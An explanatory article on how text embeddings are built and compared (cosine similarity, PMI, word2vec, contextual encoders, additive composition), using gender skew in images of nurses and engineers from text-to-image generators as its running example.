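# How text embeddings encode similarity and context, and how they shape what image generators draw

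## What are tokens, embeddings and text encoders?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a word, a phrase or a whole passage. Models learn these lists from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. Text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are programs that turn a written request (the prompt) into a picture. The part of the program that draws the picture receives the prompt only as embeddings.

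Auditors repeatedly find that asking an image generator for a nurse produces women, while asking for an engineer produces mostly men. To explain why, we need to know how the generator turns words into a picture. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" passes through all the relevant stages.

### Tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Common words get a token each, and rare words are split into pieces. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, the long but ordinary word "undoubtedly" is a single token, while "beeaaaach" is split into several, starting with "bee". When no larger piece matches, the software splits a word into single characters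 or bytes, so it can handle any input. "A photo of a nurse" has five common words, so it becomes five tokens.

The model stores one fixed list of numbers, called a token embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It first looks up the embedding for each token in the prompt. The prompt contains "a" twice, and the model retrieves the same list both times.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

A list of numbers in a fixed order is a vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, begin with vectors simple enough to make by counting. Take a word, and count how often certain other words turn up near it in Wikipedia:

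| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a vector in three dimensions. To compare two of them, multiply the entries column by column and add up the results. This is the dot product:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

For "cherry" and "information" it comes to 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. That looks like a lot of similarity. It is also more than "cherry" scores with "strawberry" (26,520), which is absurd. The trouble is that "information" is a frequent word with big counts everywhere, and the dot product rewards big counts. The cure is to divide by the length of each vector, where the length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

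cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called their cosine similarity. The "cherry" vector has length 442.1 and the "information" vector has length 5187.7, so their cosine is 40,716 / (442.1 × 5187.7) = 0.018. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996, and "cherry" and "strawberry" now score above 0.999.

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Counts are never negative, so the cosine of two count vectors is always between 0 and 1. The embeddings inside a language model have negative entries, so their cosines can be negative too. They also have far more than three dimensions, often thousands, and nobody can label these dimensions "pie" or "computer", but the same formula works.

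### The text encoder

A static embedding table has one vector for "bank", whether the word means the side of a river or a place that holds money. Lecture slides from Stanford University contrast this with a model that takes the surrounding words into account, which gives "bank" one vector after "grassy river" and a different one before "withdrew some cash". A vector that depends on the surrounding words is called a contextual embedding.

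The network that produces contextual embeddings is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models. It takes the token embeddings, adds a signal for each token's position, and passes them through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token's vector is mixed with other tokens' vectors in proportions that depend on their content. The lecture notes *Transformers* describe this operation, called attention, as "a learned, content-dependent weighted average". The model learns to set the proportions during training, when it is given a task, such as predicting the next token of a text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The last layer outputs one contextual embedding per token. At that point the two "a"s in the prompt have different vectors, and the vector for "nurse" includes some information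 from "photo".

An image generator's text encoder is the network that turns the prompt into vectors. Developers usually use an encoder that was already trained for another purpose. OpenAI trained CLIP, the encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, to match pictures with their captions, while Google trained T5 on text alone. FLUX.1-dev, the generator that *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) examines, uses both, taking a single pooled vector for the whole prompt from CLIP and a vector per token from T5. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest of the system. When CLIP is frozen, this training doesn't change the associations it learned from web captions, such as those about nurses.

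### The image model

A second network, the image model or denoiser, makes the picture. In most generators it is a diffusion model. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) summarizes how these work. In training, developers compress a captioned picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and add random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and learns to predict the noise. Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, 28 times in the paper's setup. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

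An image generator uses the vectors for "a photo of a nurse" at every denoising step, in many models through cross-attention. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the vectors influence the image. The same prompt produces a picture of a different nurse when the starting noise is different.

### Underspecified prompts and demographic skew

The prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender, age or uniform colour, but a photograph has to show all three. A prompt is underspecified with respect to any attribute it leaves open, and nearly every prompt is underspecified in some way. *A Friendly Face* (2023), an early study of the consequences, compared the people that three generators drew for "a portrait of a threatening person" and "a portrait of a friendly person". *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this filling-in "attribute hallucination", a term that covers any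 attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply. One of its examples is a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white.

That definition of bias would be too broad, because a generator has to add details the prompt leaves out to draw a nurse at all. A single picture of a woman in scrubs is not evidence of bias. This kind of bias only shows across many pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise.

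Demographic skew is the gap between a group's share of those pictures and a stated reference share. Suppose that 80 of 100 pictures of nurses show women. If the reference is equal shares, the pictures skew towards women by 30 points. But women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex* and its companion tables. Against that reference, women are underrepresented by 7.3 points. If the reference were training pictures in which 90% of nurses were women, the shortfall would be 10 points. The choice of reference can therefore change both the size and the direction of the skew. With 100 pictures and an 80% share, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the 7.3-point skew could be due to chance, but the 30-point skew is unlikely to be.

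Figures on the makeup of training data are hard to find, but Smith and colleagues cite one case from Seshadri and colleagues (2024). About 10% of the engineers in the generated images were women, compared with 25% in the training set. The generated share was 40 percentage points below parity, 15 below the training data, and about 9 below the 19.3% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives for architecture and engineering occupations.

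Smith and colleagues treat parity and workforce shares as two different notions of fairness, and no measurement can show which is right. The training-data share is the most useful of the three references for finding the source of a skew, because it separates the skew already in the data from the skew the generator added.

Workforce shares are also hard to apply because prompts don't include official job codes. This hardly matters for "nurse", but it matters a great deal for "cleaner", since women are 36.2% of American janitors and building cleaners and 86.4% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), an audit of four generations of Stable Diffusion, used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. The same average on the Bureau's 2025 figures is 55%.

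### Counting the people in the pictures

A person or a program also has to sort the images into groups. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) sorted 15,000 images from six generators by hand, replacing 68 that showed no person or showed a man and a woman together. Bigger audits need classifiers. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which covers 3.2 million images, uses one program to find every person in a picture and a language model that can also process images to label each person a man or a woman.

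Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis package. One of them checked 50 of its labels by eye and agreed with 48. They concede that this check is limited (48 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 86% to 99%), but most of the skews they report are too large for errors on that scale to explain. A smaller worry is that they switched off the option that makes DeepFace stop when it finds no face. The software then labels the whole picture, so it would assign a gender to a picture of an empty hospital ward.

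All of these labels record how a figure looks to a viewer. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out that the people in generated images are fictional and have no actual gender or ethnicity, and that appearance could not establish a real person's gender or ethnicity either. They therefore avoid assigning such labels and compare the images with others whose prompts name a gender and an ethnicity. *A Large Scale Analysis* is more permissive, arguing that labels of perceived gender do less harm on generated images than on photographs because there is no real person to misidentify.

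The available tools also limit what an audit can find. *Embedding Arithmetic* covers only men and women, because detectors for other genders are unavailable, and only four racial groups, on which its classifier had proved reliable. An audit limited to these categories will not reveal that a generator never draws anyone outside them. The classifier may also have learned the same stereotypes as the generator. Language models that label images have gender biases too, and may judge gender by the background instead of the person. They could then label an ambiguous figure in a hospital corridor as a woman, which would inflate the skew being measured.

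### The tracing question

Suppose a generator draws 95 of every 100 nurses as women, and the labels are correct. That result alone wouldn't show which stage determined their gender. Luccioni and colleagues call text-to-image generators "systems" rather than "models" because many components contribute to the picture and it is hard to work out which is responsible for what.

Details the user didn't specify can first enter before the text encoder processes the prompt. Some products use a language model to expand the prompt, following a fixed instruction from the developer (the system prompt). *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) shows an example in which "a cab driver" becomes a long description of a man with a "weathered face". Because the expanded prompt specifies a man, the image model's own biases have little effect on the driver's gender.

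Even when the prompt isn't rewritten, the vector for "nurse" may already lean towards "woman". Or the vector may be fairly neutral, and the image model may have learned from its own training pictures that nurses are women. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) look for the part of the image model that settles choices the prompt leaves open. The usual method is to inject a different prompt at selected layers and see what changes in the picture. They object that this traces attributes stated in a prompt, and that unstated attributes may take another route through the model.

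Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image model's internal state partway through generation. Some questions were about things in the prompt, and others were about details missing from it, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a" (dark green). Answers about things in the prompt were about equally accurate at steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28. Answers about the missing details tended to improve over these steps, only slightly for layout and lighting but much more for clothing, hair and colour, which suggests that the image model works out these details later.

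The vectors may contain information that the prompt's words don't state. If a nurse's gender is readable at step 6, the image model may have determined it in the first few steps, or the text encoder may have supplied it before step 1.

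## Why do related words get nearby vectors?

A language model learns only from text, so anything in its vector for "nurse", including a lean towards "woman", comes from the words around "nurse" in that text. Long before anyone trained a neural network on text, linguists suspected that context might be enough to learn what a word means. The distributional hypothesis, which Zellig Harris put forward in the 1950s, holds that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "nurse", "midwife" and "doctor" all fit the gap in "the ___ took her pulse", but "bridge" doesn't.

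### From counts to associations

Raw counts are a poor measure of a word's company, even after dividing by length. Take some invented counts of how often three occupations occur near four other words:

| | the | she | he | ward | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 300 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 400 |
| midwife | 75 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| engineer | 375 | 25 | 88 | 12 | 500 |
| total | 750 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

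The rows for "nurse" and "midwife" have a cosine of 1.00, which seems right, but "nurse" and "engineer" score 0.97. Nearly all of that comes from "the", which turns up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) removes the problem by comparing each count with the count we would expect by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs with context word c, #(w) and #(c) are their totals, and |D| is the number of pairs in the whole table. "Nurse" accounts for 400 of the 1,000 pairs and "she" for 100, so chance alone would bring them together 400 × 100 / 1,000 = 40 times. They actually meet 60 times. The ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm to base 2 is 0.58. "Nurse" and "he" meet 10 times instead of 40, which gives −2. The full table is:

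| | the | she | he | ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0 | 0.58 | −2.00 | 0.58 |
| midwife | 0 | 0.58 | −2.32 | 0.68 |
| engineer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.82 | −1.06 |

"The" has dropped out. "Nurse" and "midwife" still have a cosine above 0.99, while "nurse" and "engineer" are now at −0.78.

### What word2vec learns

Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, made word vectors popular. It learns them without building a table like this. It starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when the word is in focus (w) and one for when it is part of another word's context (c). Then it goes through the text and, for each pair of focus and context words, adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product w · c. For each pair, it also draws k context words at random and lowers their dot products with w, which is called negative sampling.

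In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where all this nudging ends. Write x for w · c and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the function word2vec uses to turn a dot product into a probability. Over the whole text, the upward pushes on one pair add up to #(w, c) · σ(−x), and the downward pushes to k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(x). Training settles where the two are equal. Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, that happens when

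w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, all shifted down by the same constant. It finds two thin tables of vectors whose products reproduce that larger table. With five random words per real one and natural logarithms, the target in the example is −1.20 for "nurse" and "she", and −3.00 for "nurse" and "he".

The derivation assumes enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its own target, but in practice there are far too few. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words. With k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 29% at 500 dimensions and 7% at 1,000. When the vectors can't match every target, the objective favors frequent pairs.

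This result ties words to their contexts, and the question was about words and other words. Levy and Goldberg remark that they know of no formal proof that similar words end up with large dot products. But there is a good reason to expect similar vectors, and it lies in the updates themselves. Adding up the pushes on a single word's vector gives

change in w ∝ Σ over c of [ #(w, c) · σ(−w · c) − k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(w · c) ] · c

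Each update to a word's vector is a weighted sum of context vectors, with weights that depend on how often the word appears in each context. "Nurse" and "midwife" appear in the same contexts in nearly the same proportions, so training moves their vectors in nearly the same direction, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. The vector for "nurse" moves faster because the word is more frequent.

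### The same effect in language models

Much of the argument for word2vec also applies to modern language models, because their training task is similar. To predict a token, the model computes a contextual vector h from the surrounding text and compares it with a stored vector E_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The probability of v is proportional to exp(E_v · h). To predict well, the model therefore needs vectors that reflect which contexts each token tends to appear in.

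Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turns this into a theorem. It measures how differently two tokens behave by the Hellinger distance H between their context distributions P and Q, meaning the probabilities of finding each token in each possible context:

H² = 1 − Σ √( P(x) · Q(x) )

H is 0 if the tokens occur in exactly the same contexts in the same proportions, and 1 if they share none. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two tokens' embeddings, then

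√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − δ ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + δ

Without δ, tokens with the same contexts must have the same embedding, and tokens with very different contexts must be far apart.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the model turns dot products into probabilities as above, which is standard. Second, the contextual vectors vary enough in every direction in which token embeddings differ. This keeps the constant b above zero; otherwise, two embeddings could be far apart without affecting predictions. Third, the model predicts accurately. This matters because δ = √(ε / p) grows with the average prediction error ε, where p is the frequency of the rarer token.

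That last condition is demanding. H can never exceed 1, so the bounds are useless unless ε is smaller than p. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the average frequency is 0.00001, and I doubt any real model's average error is that low. Wang warns only that the result is unreliable for rare tokens, but on these numbers most tokens count as rare. I therefore put more weight on the mechanism than on the guarantee. In Wang's simulation, a small model that learned only to predict the next token in an artificial language placed 16 groups of tokens roughly as the theory predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between embedding distance and context difference.

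Many models keep their input token embeddings in a separate table from their output vectors. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, worked out what moves the input embeddings during training. To a first approximation, a token's input embedding moves towards a mix of the output vectors of the tokens that follow it, weighted by how often each one follows. Its output vector moves towards a mix of the input embeddings of the tokens that precede it.

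Yao and Xu tested the idea on small networks that learn to add. Each input contains a number and two "anchor" tokens, which stand for numbers from 11 to 20, and the network has to give the total. In one version, the anchors differed only in the answers they went with, and their embeddings soon formed a numerical order, with 11 most like 12 and least like 20. In another, all the anchors had the same spread of answers, so only the accompanying numbers differed, and the order emerged more slowly. When Yao and Xu removed both differences, a simple linear network learned embeddings that pointed in nearly the same direction for all ten anchors. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the statistics of the data and the geometry of the embeddings changed as a result.

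Yao and Xu also trained models with the Qwen2.5 design on parts of the Pile, a public collection of real text. Tokens with similar next-token distributions tended to get similar embeddings, and the match was best among the most similar pairs. Statistics from the same texts also reproduced the main clusters in a finished model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the ordering of its digits. Yao and Xu caution that this may not work for every model, since it depends on the actual training data and the random starting values. Their analysis also leaves out attention, so it covers immediate neighbours much better than words further away.

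### How near is "nearby"?

In a modern language model, even related tokens are not very close. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 4,096 tokens from each of eight recent models and compared each token with the rest of its model's vocabulary. The mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on the model, and at least 94.8% of pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero, which means their vectors were almost at right angles.

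Each token does have a few closer neighbours. The cosine with the nearest one averaged between 0.23 and 0.49, and the number of neighbours above 0.3 averaged between 0.4 and 12. These cosines are well below the 0.99 in the toy example, but chance can't explain them. Among 130,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.07.

Many of a word's closest neighbours are variants of the same word. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) finds that groups like "cat", "Cat" and "cats" account for many of the most similar pairs, while "cat" and "dog" are less alike. Guha speculates that "cat" and "dog" are similar because both lean towards a shared "animal" direction, rather than directly towards each other.

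Older and smaller models can have very different average cosines. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured a mean of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 for a version of Google's BERT that ignores capitalization, but 0.14 for a version that preserves it. The survey's three T5 models, from the same family as one of FLUX's encoders, averaged between 0.06 and 0.12. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore indicate a close relationship in most of the recent models but a below-average one in the BERT version that averaged 0.44. Guha also found both high and low averages across dozens of models. Nearly all the models with high averages use one table for both input and output, although some models with a shared table have low averages.

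### Room for many concepts

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles. The vocabulary alone can be more than 30 times larger, and a model also has to represent things that no single token names. Allowing angles that are nearly right makes far more room. When Guha had a computer spread vectors out as evenly as possible, the results fitted

k ≤ d · exp(d · ε² / 1.293)

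where d is the number of dimensions, k is the number of directions, and ε is now the largest cosine allowed between any two, ignoring its sign. For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and Guha's estimate of 0.0645 for ε, this comes to about two billion directions. A version of the formula with more adjustable constants gives 40 million. Two fits to the same data that differ by a factor of 50 should not inspire much confidence in either number, and Guha stresses that they describe available room, not how much of it a model uses. Still, both are vastly more than 4,096.

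Concept directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, because a network can detect a concept by taking a dot product with its direction. Suppose a vector is the sum of 100 unrelated directions of length 1, whose cosines with one another are typically about 0.016, positive or negative. The vector's dot product with one of these directions is 1 from the concept itself, plus or minus about 0.16 of interference from the other 99. Without the concept, only the interference would remain, so it is easy to tell whether the concept is present. Guha recounts that Anthropic researchers extracted millions of such directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and could steer the model predictably by strengthening them.

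### King, man, woman, queen

If concepts are directions, then the step from "man" to "woman" might be the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This is the best-known claim about word vectors:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

PMI shows why it could be true. Suppose that swapping "king" for "queen" changes the probability of each nearby word by the same factor as swapping "man" for "woman". For example, both swaps might make "she" more likely by one factor and "beard" less likely by another. PMI is a logarithm, so equal factors become equal differences, and the two steps match in every column of the table.

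*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of language in which this holds exactly. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. In this model, vectors made from PMI give perfect analogies. Vectors made from the same ratios without the logarithm give near-perfect analogies only in special cases, and the logarithm also worked better on Wikipedia text. The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work when researchers delete the co-occurrences of masculine words with their feminine counterparts. They still work because the rest of the vocabulary contains plenty of evidence about how "feminine" changes a word's contexts.

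Real words don't fit neatly into lists of independent attributes. "Queen" also appears in text about bees, chess pieces and a rock band, none of which has anything to do with the difference between a man and a woman. When Guha tried the sum on a language model's token embeddings, "queen" was in the top 40 results but not first, even after he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women".

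Without that exclusion, the closest word to "king − man + woman" would usually be "king". If the three starting vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, the result has a cosine of 1/√3 = 0.58 with "king", which is higher than most tokens reach with their nearest neighbour. The analogy is decent evidence of a shared gender direction, but not a reliable way to find a particular word.

### Why "nurse" leans towards "she"

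The training procedure doesn't separate facts about language from facts about society, or either from prejudice. In the invented table, "nurse" goes with "she" as strongly as with "ward", and both associations enter its vector in the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that word vectors also complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) starts from this example. These analogies are loose, so one striking answer doesn't prove much, and it is better to test whole lists of words.

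Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published such a test in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair up concepts, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y (say, caring and technical occupations), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (say, female and male terms). The lean of a single word w is

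s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size compares the two target lists:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they split the target words into two new lists in every possible way and counted how often the new lists gave a larger difference.

The study used ready-made vectors from GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors for flowers were closer to pleasant words than those for insects were (effect size d = 1.50), and the same was true of European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). The vectors reproduced every human bias the study tested for. In a related test on 50 occupations,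 how strongly an occupation's vector was associated with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of the American workforce in that occupation.

That correlation is impressive, but it doesn't show that the vectors record the workforce accurately, because it would be just as high if web text doubled every gender gap. The effect size is also easy to misread, because it measures how cleanly the two lists separate, however small the gap between them. If every caring occupation leaned towards women by about 0.021 and every technical one by about 0.019, d would be close to its maximum of 2, even though all the occupations lean the same way by almost the same amount.

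Later researchers have found the same associations in newer models. *RPAM* (2026), which introduces a different association measure, reproduced every WEAT association it tested in GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job advertisements, using two embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Advertisements written in assertive language were closer to male words than advertisements written in caring language were, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

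It is much less certain whether such a bias affects what a system does. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no reliable correlation between bias in the representations and bias in applications. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers one explanation: an association can be obvious in word lists but faint in the sentences people write. Its bias detectors scored perfectly on artificial texts that differed only in the group they mentioned, but scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where guessing would score 0.5.

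## Is the embedding of a phrase a weighted sum of its words?

A prompt is usually a phrase, so it matters how much of the lean in "nurse" remains in the vector for "a photo of a nurse". The simplest theory, additive composition, approximates a phrase's vector by a plain or weighted sum of its words' vectors. A word's WEAT score is the dot product of its vector, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction. So if this theory holds with a plain sum of length-1 word vectors, the phrase's lean is the sum of its words' leans divided by the length of the summed vector. For example, if "nurse" leans towards female words by 0.10, "photo" doesn't lean at all, and their vectors are at right angles, then "photo" + "nurse" leans by 0.10 / √2, or about 0.07.

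### The candidate rules

Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared several ways to combine two word vectors, u and v. They illustrated them with invented counts for "horse" and "run" near five other words. The table adds dilation, a rule from their later work:

| | Formula | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horse" | u | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
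| "run" | v | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plain sum | u + v | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 0.4u + 0.6v | 0.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Elementwise product | uᵢ × vᵢ | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Dilation, λ = 2 | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 156 | 1,824 | 816 | 1,584 | 384 |

The sum includes the values from both words, while the product keeps only what they share, so the value for "jockey" drops to zero because "run" never occurs near it. Dilation stretches v ("run") in the direction of u ("horse"). Here u · u is 156 and u · v is 96, so the result is 156 times "run" plus 96 times "horse". This is still a weighted sum, but the weights depend on how similar the two words are.

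Linear regression is more flexible:

p = Au + Bv

A and B are matrices (tables of learned numbers), so each entry of the phrase vector p can depend on every entry of both word vectors. But the same two matrices are used for every pair of words. *No Word is an Island*, a 2019 paper on composition, points out that a single transformation of this kind can't capture how particular words interact.

### Sum or product?

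Mitchell and Lapata asked volunteers to rate the similarity of short sentences. "The fire glowed" is closer to "the fire burned" than to "the fire beamed", but "the face glowed" is closer to "the face beamed" than to "the face burned". A good rule for combining word vectors therefore has to let the noun change the verb's meaning. Simply adding the vectors failed, giving an average cosine of 0.59 both for sentence pairs that should be similar and for pairs that should not. Multiplying them element by element gave 0.42 and 0.28. The multiplication scores correlated with the individual ratings at only 0.17, although the volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.40.

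*Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) tested two-word phrases, and the product again did better than the sum. For adjectives with nouns, the product's correlation with human ratings was 0.46, against 0.36 for the sum. But the sum did better (0.37 against 0.25) when each word was represented by its share in 100 topics. Most of those shares are close to zero, so multiplying them loses information.

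Addition's poor results here depend on the scale of the vectors. Each entry in Mitchell and Lapata's main vectors was a ratio that measured how many times more likely a context word was to appear near the target word than elsewhere. PMI is the logarithm of that ratio, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Since word2vec's dot products approximate PMI, adding two word2vec vectors is roughly equivalent to multiplying two vectors of ratios entry by entry.

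*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), an early word2vec paper, likens adding word vectors to a logical AND, because adding the vectors roughly multiplies the likelihoods of nearby words. If "Russian" makes "Volga" eight times likelier to appear nearby and "river" makes it ten times likelier, together they make it 80 times likelier. "Moscow" might be 20 times likelier near "Russian" but no likelier near "river", so its combined score is only 20. Words that fit both contexts score highest, which is why "Russian" + "river" ends up near "Volga River".

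### Why frequent words should count for less

If the vectors of different words all have length 1 and are at right angles, the sums for "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a bridge" have a cosine of 6/7, or about 0.86, even though one picture shows a person and the other a bridge. Both sums contain "a" twice, "photo" once and "of" once, so their dot product is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and each has a squared length of 7. Without "a" and "of", the cosine would be 0.5.

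Giving uninformative words like "a" and "of" small weights lets the other words determine the direction of the sum. Mitchell and Lapata warn that vector lengths also act as weights. If one word's vector is twice as long as another's, the difference doesn't affect their cosine similarity, but it gives the longer vector more influence on their sum.

*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) used a related correction. It subtracted the average word vector from every vector, with frequent words counting for more in the average. It then added the vectors for the words in phrases such as "card game" and checked whether the phrase's own vector was among the ten nearest to the sum. With word2vec, the phrase's vector was among the ten nearest 1.7 times as often after the correction as before.

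### Testing the rules on modern models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six rules on 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache". They used BERT and three newer embedding models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Each model embedded the compound and its two parts separately, and each rule had to predict the compound's vector from the other two. The mean cosines between the predicted and true vectors were:

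| Rule | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | Mean of these three | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Weighted sum | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.773 | 0.891 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Product | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.026 | −0.610 |
| Linear regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.868 | 0.932 |
| Small neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.932 |

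The product fails because these vectors have negative entries. Where both words have a negative entry, their product is positive, so the prediction has the wrong sign.

Learned weights did almost no better than a plain sum. The first word's weight was 1.36 times the second's for Google's model, 1.34 times for Mistral's and 1.10 times for OpenAI's. Even if the two words' vectors are equally long and at right angles, a ratio of 1.36 changes the direction of their sum by less than nine degrees.

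Regression did better, but it has far more numbers to adjust. For OpenAI's model, it predicts each of 3,072 entries from 6,144 inputs and is fitted to at most 8,956 examples. Nagar and colleagues say they held back a fifth of the data to test the neural network but mention no such split for the regression, so some of its lead could come from overfitting.

Some of the plain sum's errors may also come from the word vectors themselves. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that many embedding models learn from pairs of sentences, so a single word may be unlike anything they were trained to handle. The vector for "book" could represent the word poorly even before anyone adds it to the vector for "store".

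Nagar and colleagues also combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns. For the 300 phrases with colors, they compared the sum with other ways of expressing the same thing. With Google's and Mistral's models, the order of similarity to "red ball" was roughly:

1. "red-colored ball"
2. "red" + "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" or "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

With OpenAI's model, the sum was no longer clearly ahead of the paraphrases in third place.

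It isn't surprising that the sum beats the single words. If u and v have length 1, the cosine of their sum with any third vector w is

[cos(u, w) + cos(v, w)] / |u + v|

and |u + v| can't be more than 2. When the two cosines are positive, the sum therefore always does at least as well as their average. Beating a full paraphrase is more impressive.

### Why a cosine needs a baseline

BERT has the highest cosine for the plain sum, at 0.891, yet Nagar and colleagues conclude that it is the least compositional of the four models, because unrelated compounds also have high cosines in BERT. Its 0.891 is therefore weak evidence that a sum has the meaning of its compound. They measured the cosines of 1,000 random pairs, such as "bookstore" and "seashell", and compared their distribution with that of the cosines between sums and their compounds. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0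 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was about 0.82 for each of the three newer models but only 0.29 for BERT.

Even this baseline is slightly too low, which makes the sums look better than they should. It compares one compound with another, while the test compares a compound with a sum. Adding vectors strengthens whatever they have in common, which raises the cosine. If every pair of vectors in a model had a cosine of 0.80, the sum of two unrelated words would have a cosine of 1.6 / √3.6 = 0.84 with any compound. A fairer baseline would compare each compound with sums of unrelated words.

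### Architecture or training?

Nagar and colleagues also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough", by randomly joining parts of real ones. With Mistral's model, the plain sum of the parts' embeddings had a mean cosine similarity of 0.862 with the embeddings of the new compounds, compared with 0.854 for real ones. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training.

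That doesn't follow, because learning from some cases often helps with new ones. The model had probably never seen "zoodough", but it had seen "zoo", "dough" and many other compounds. BERT is also a transformer, and Nagar and colleagues list its training objective among the possible reasons for its poor result.

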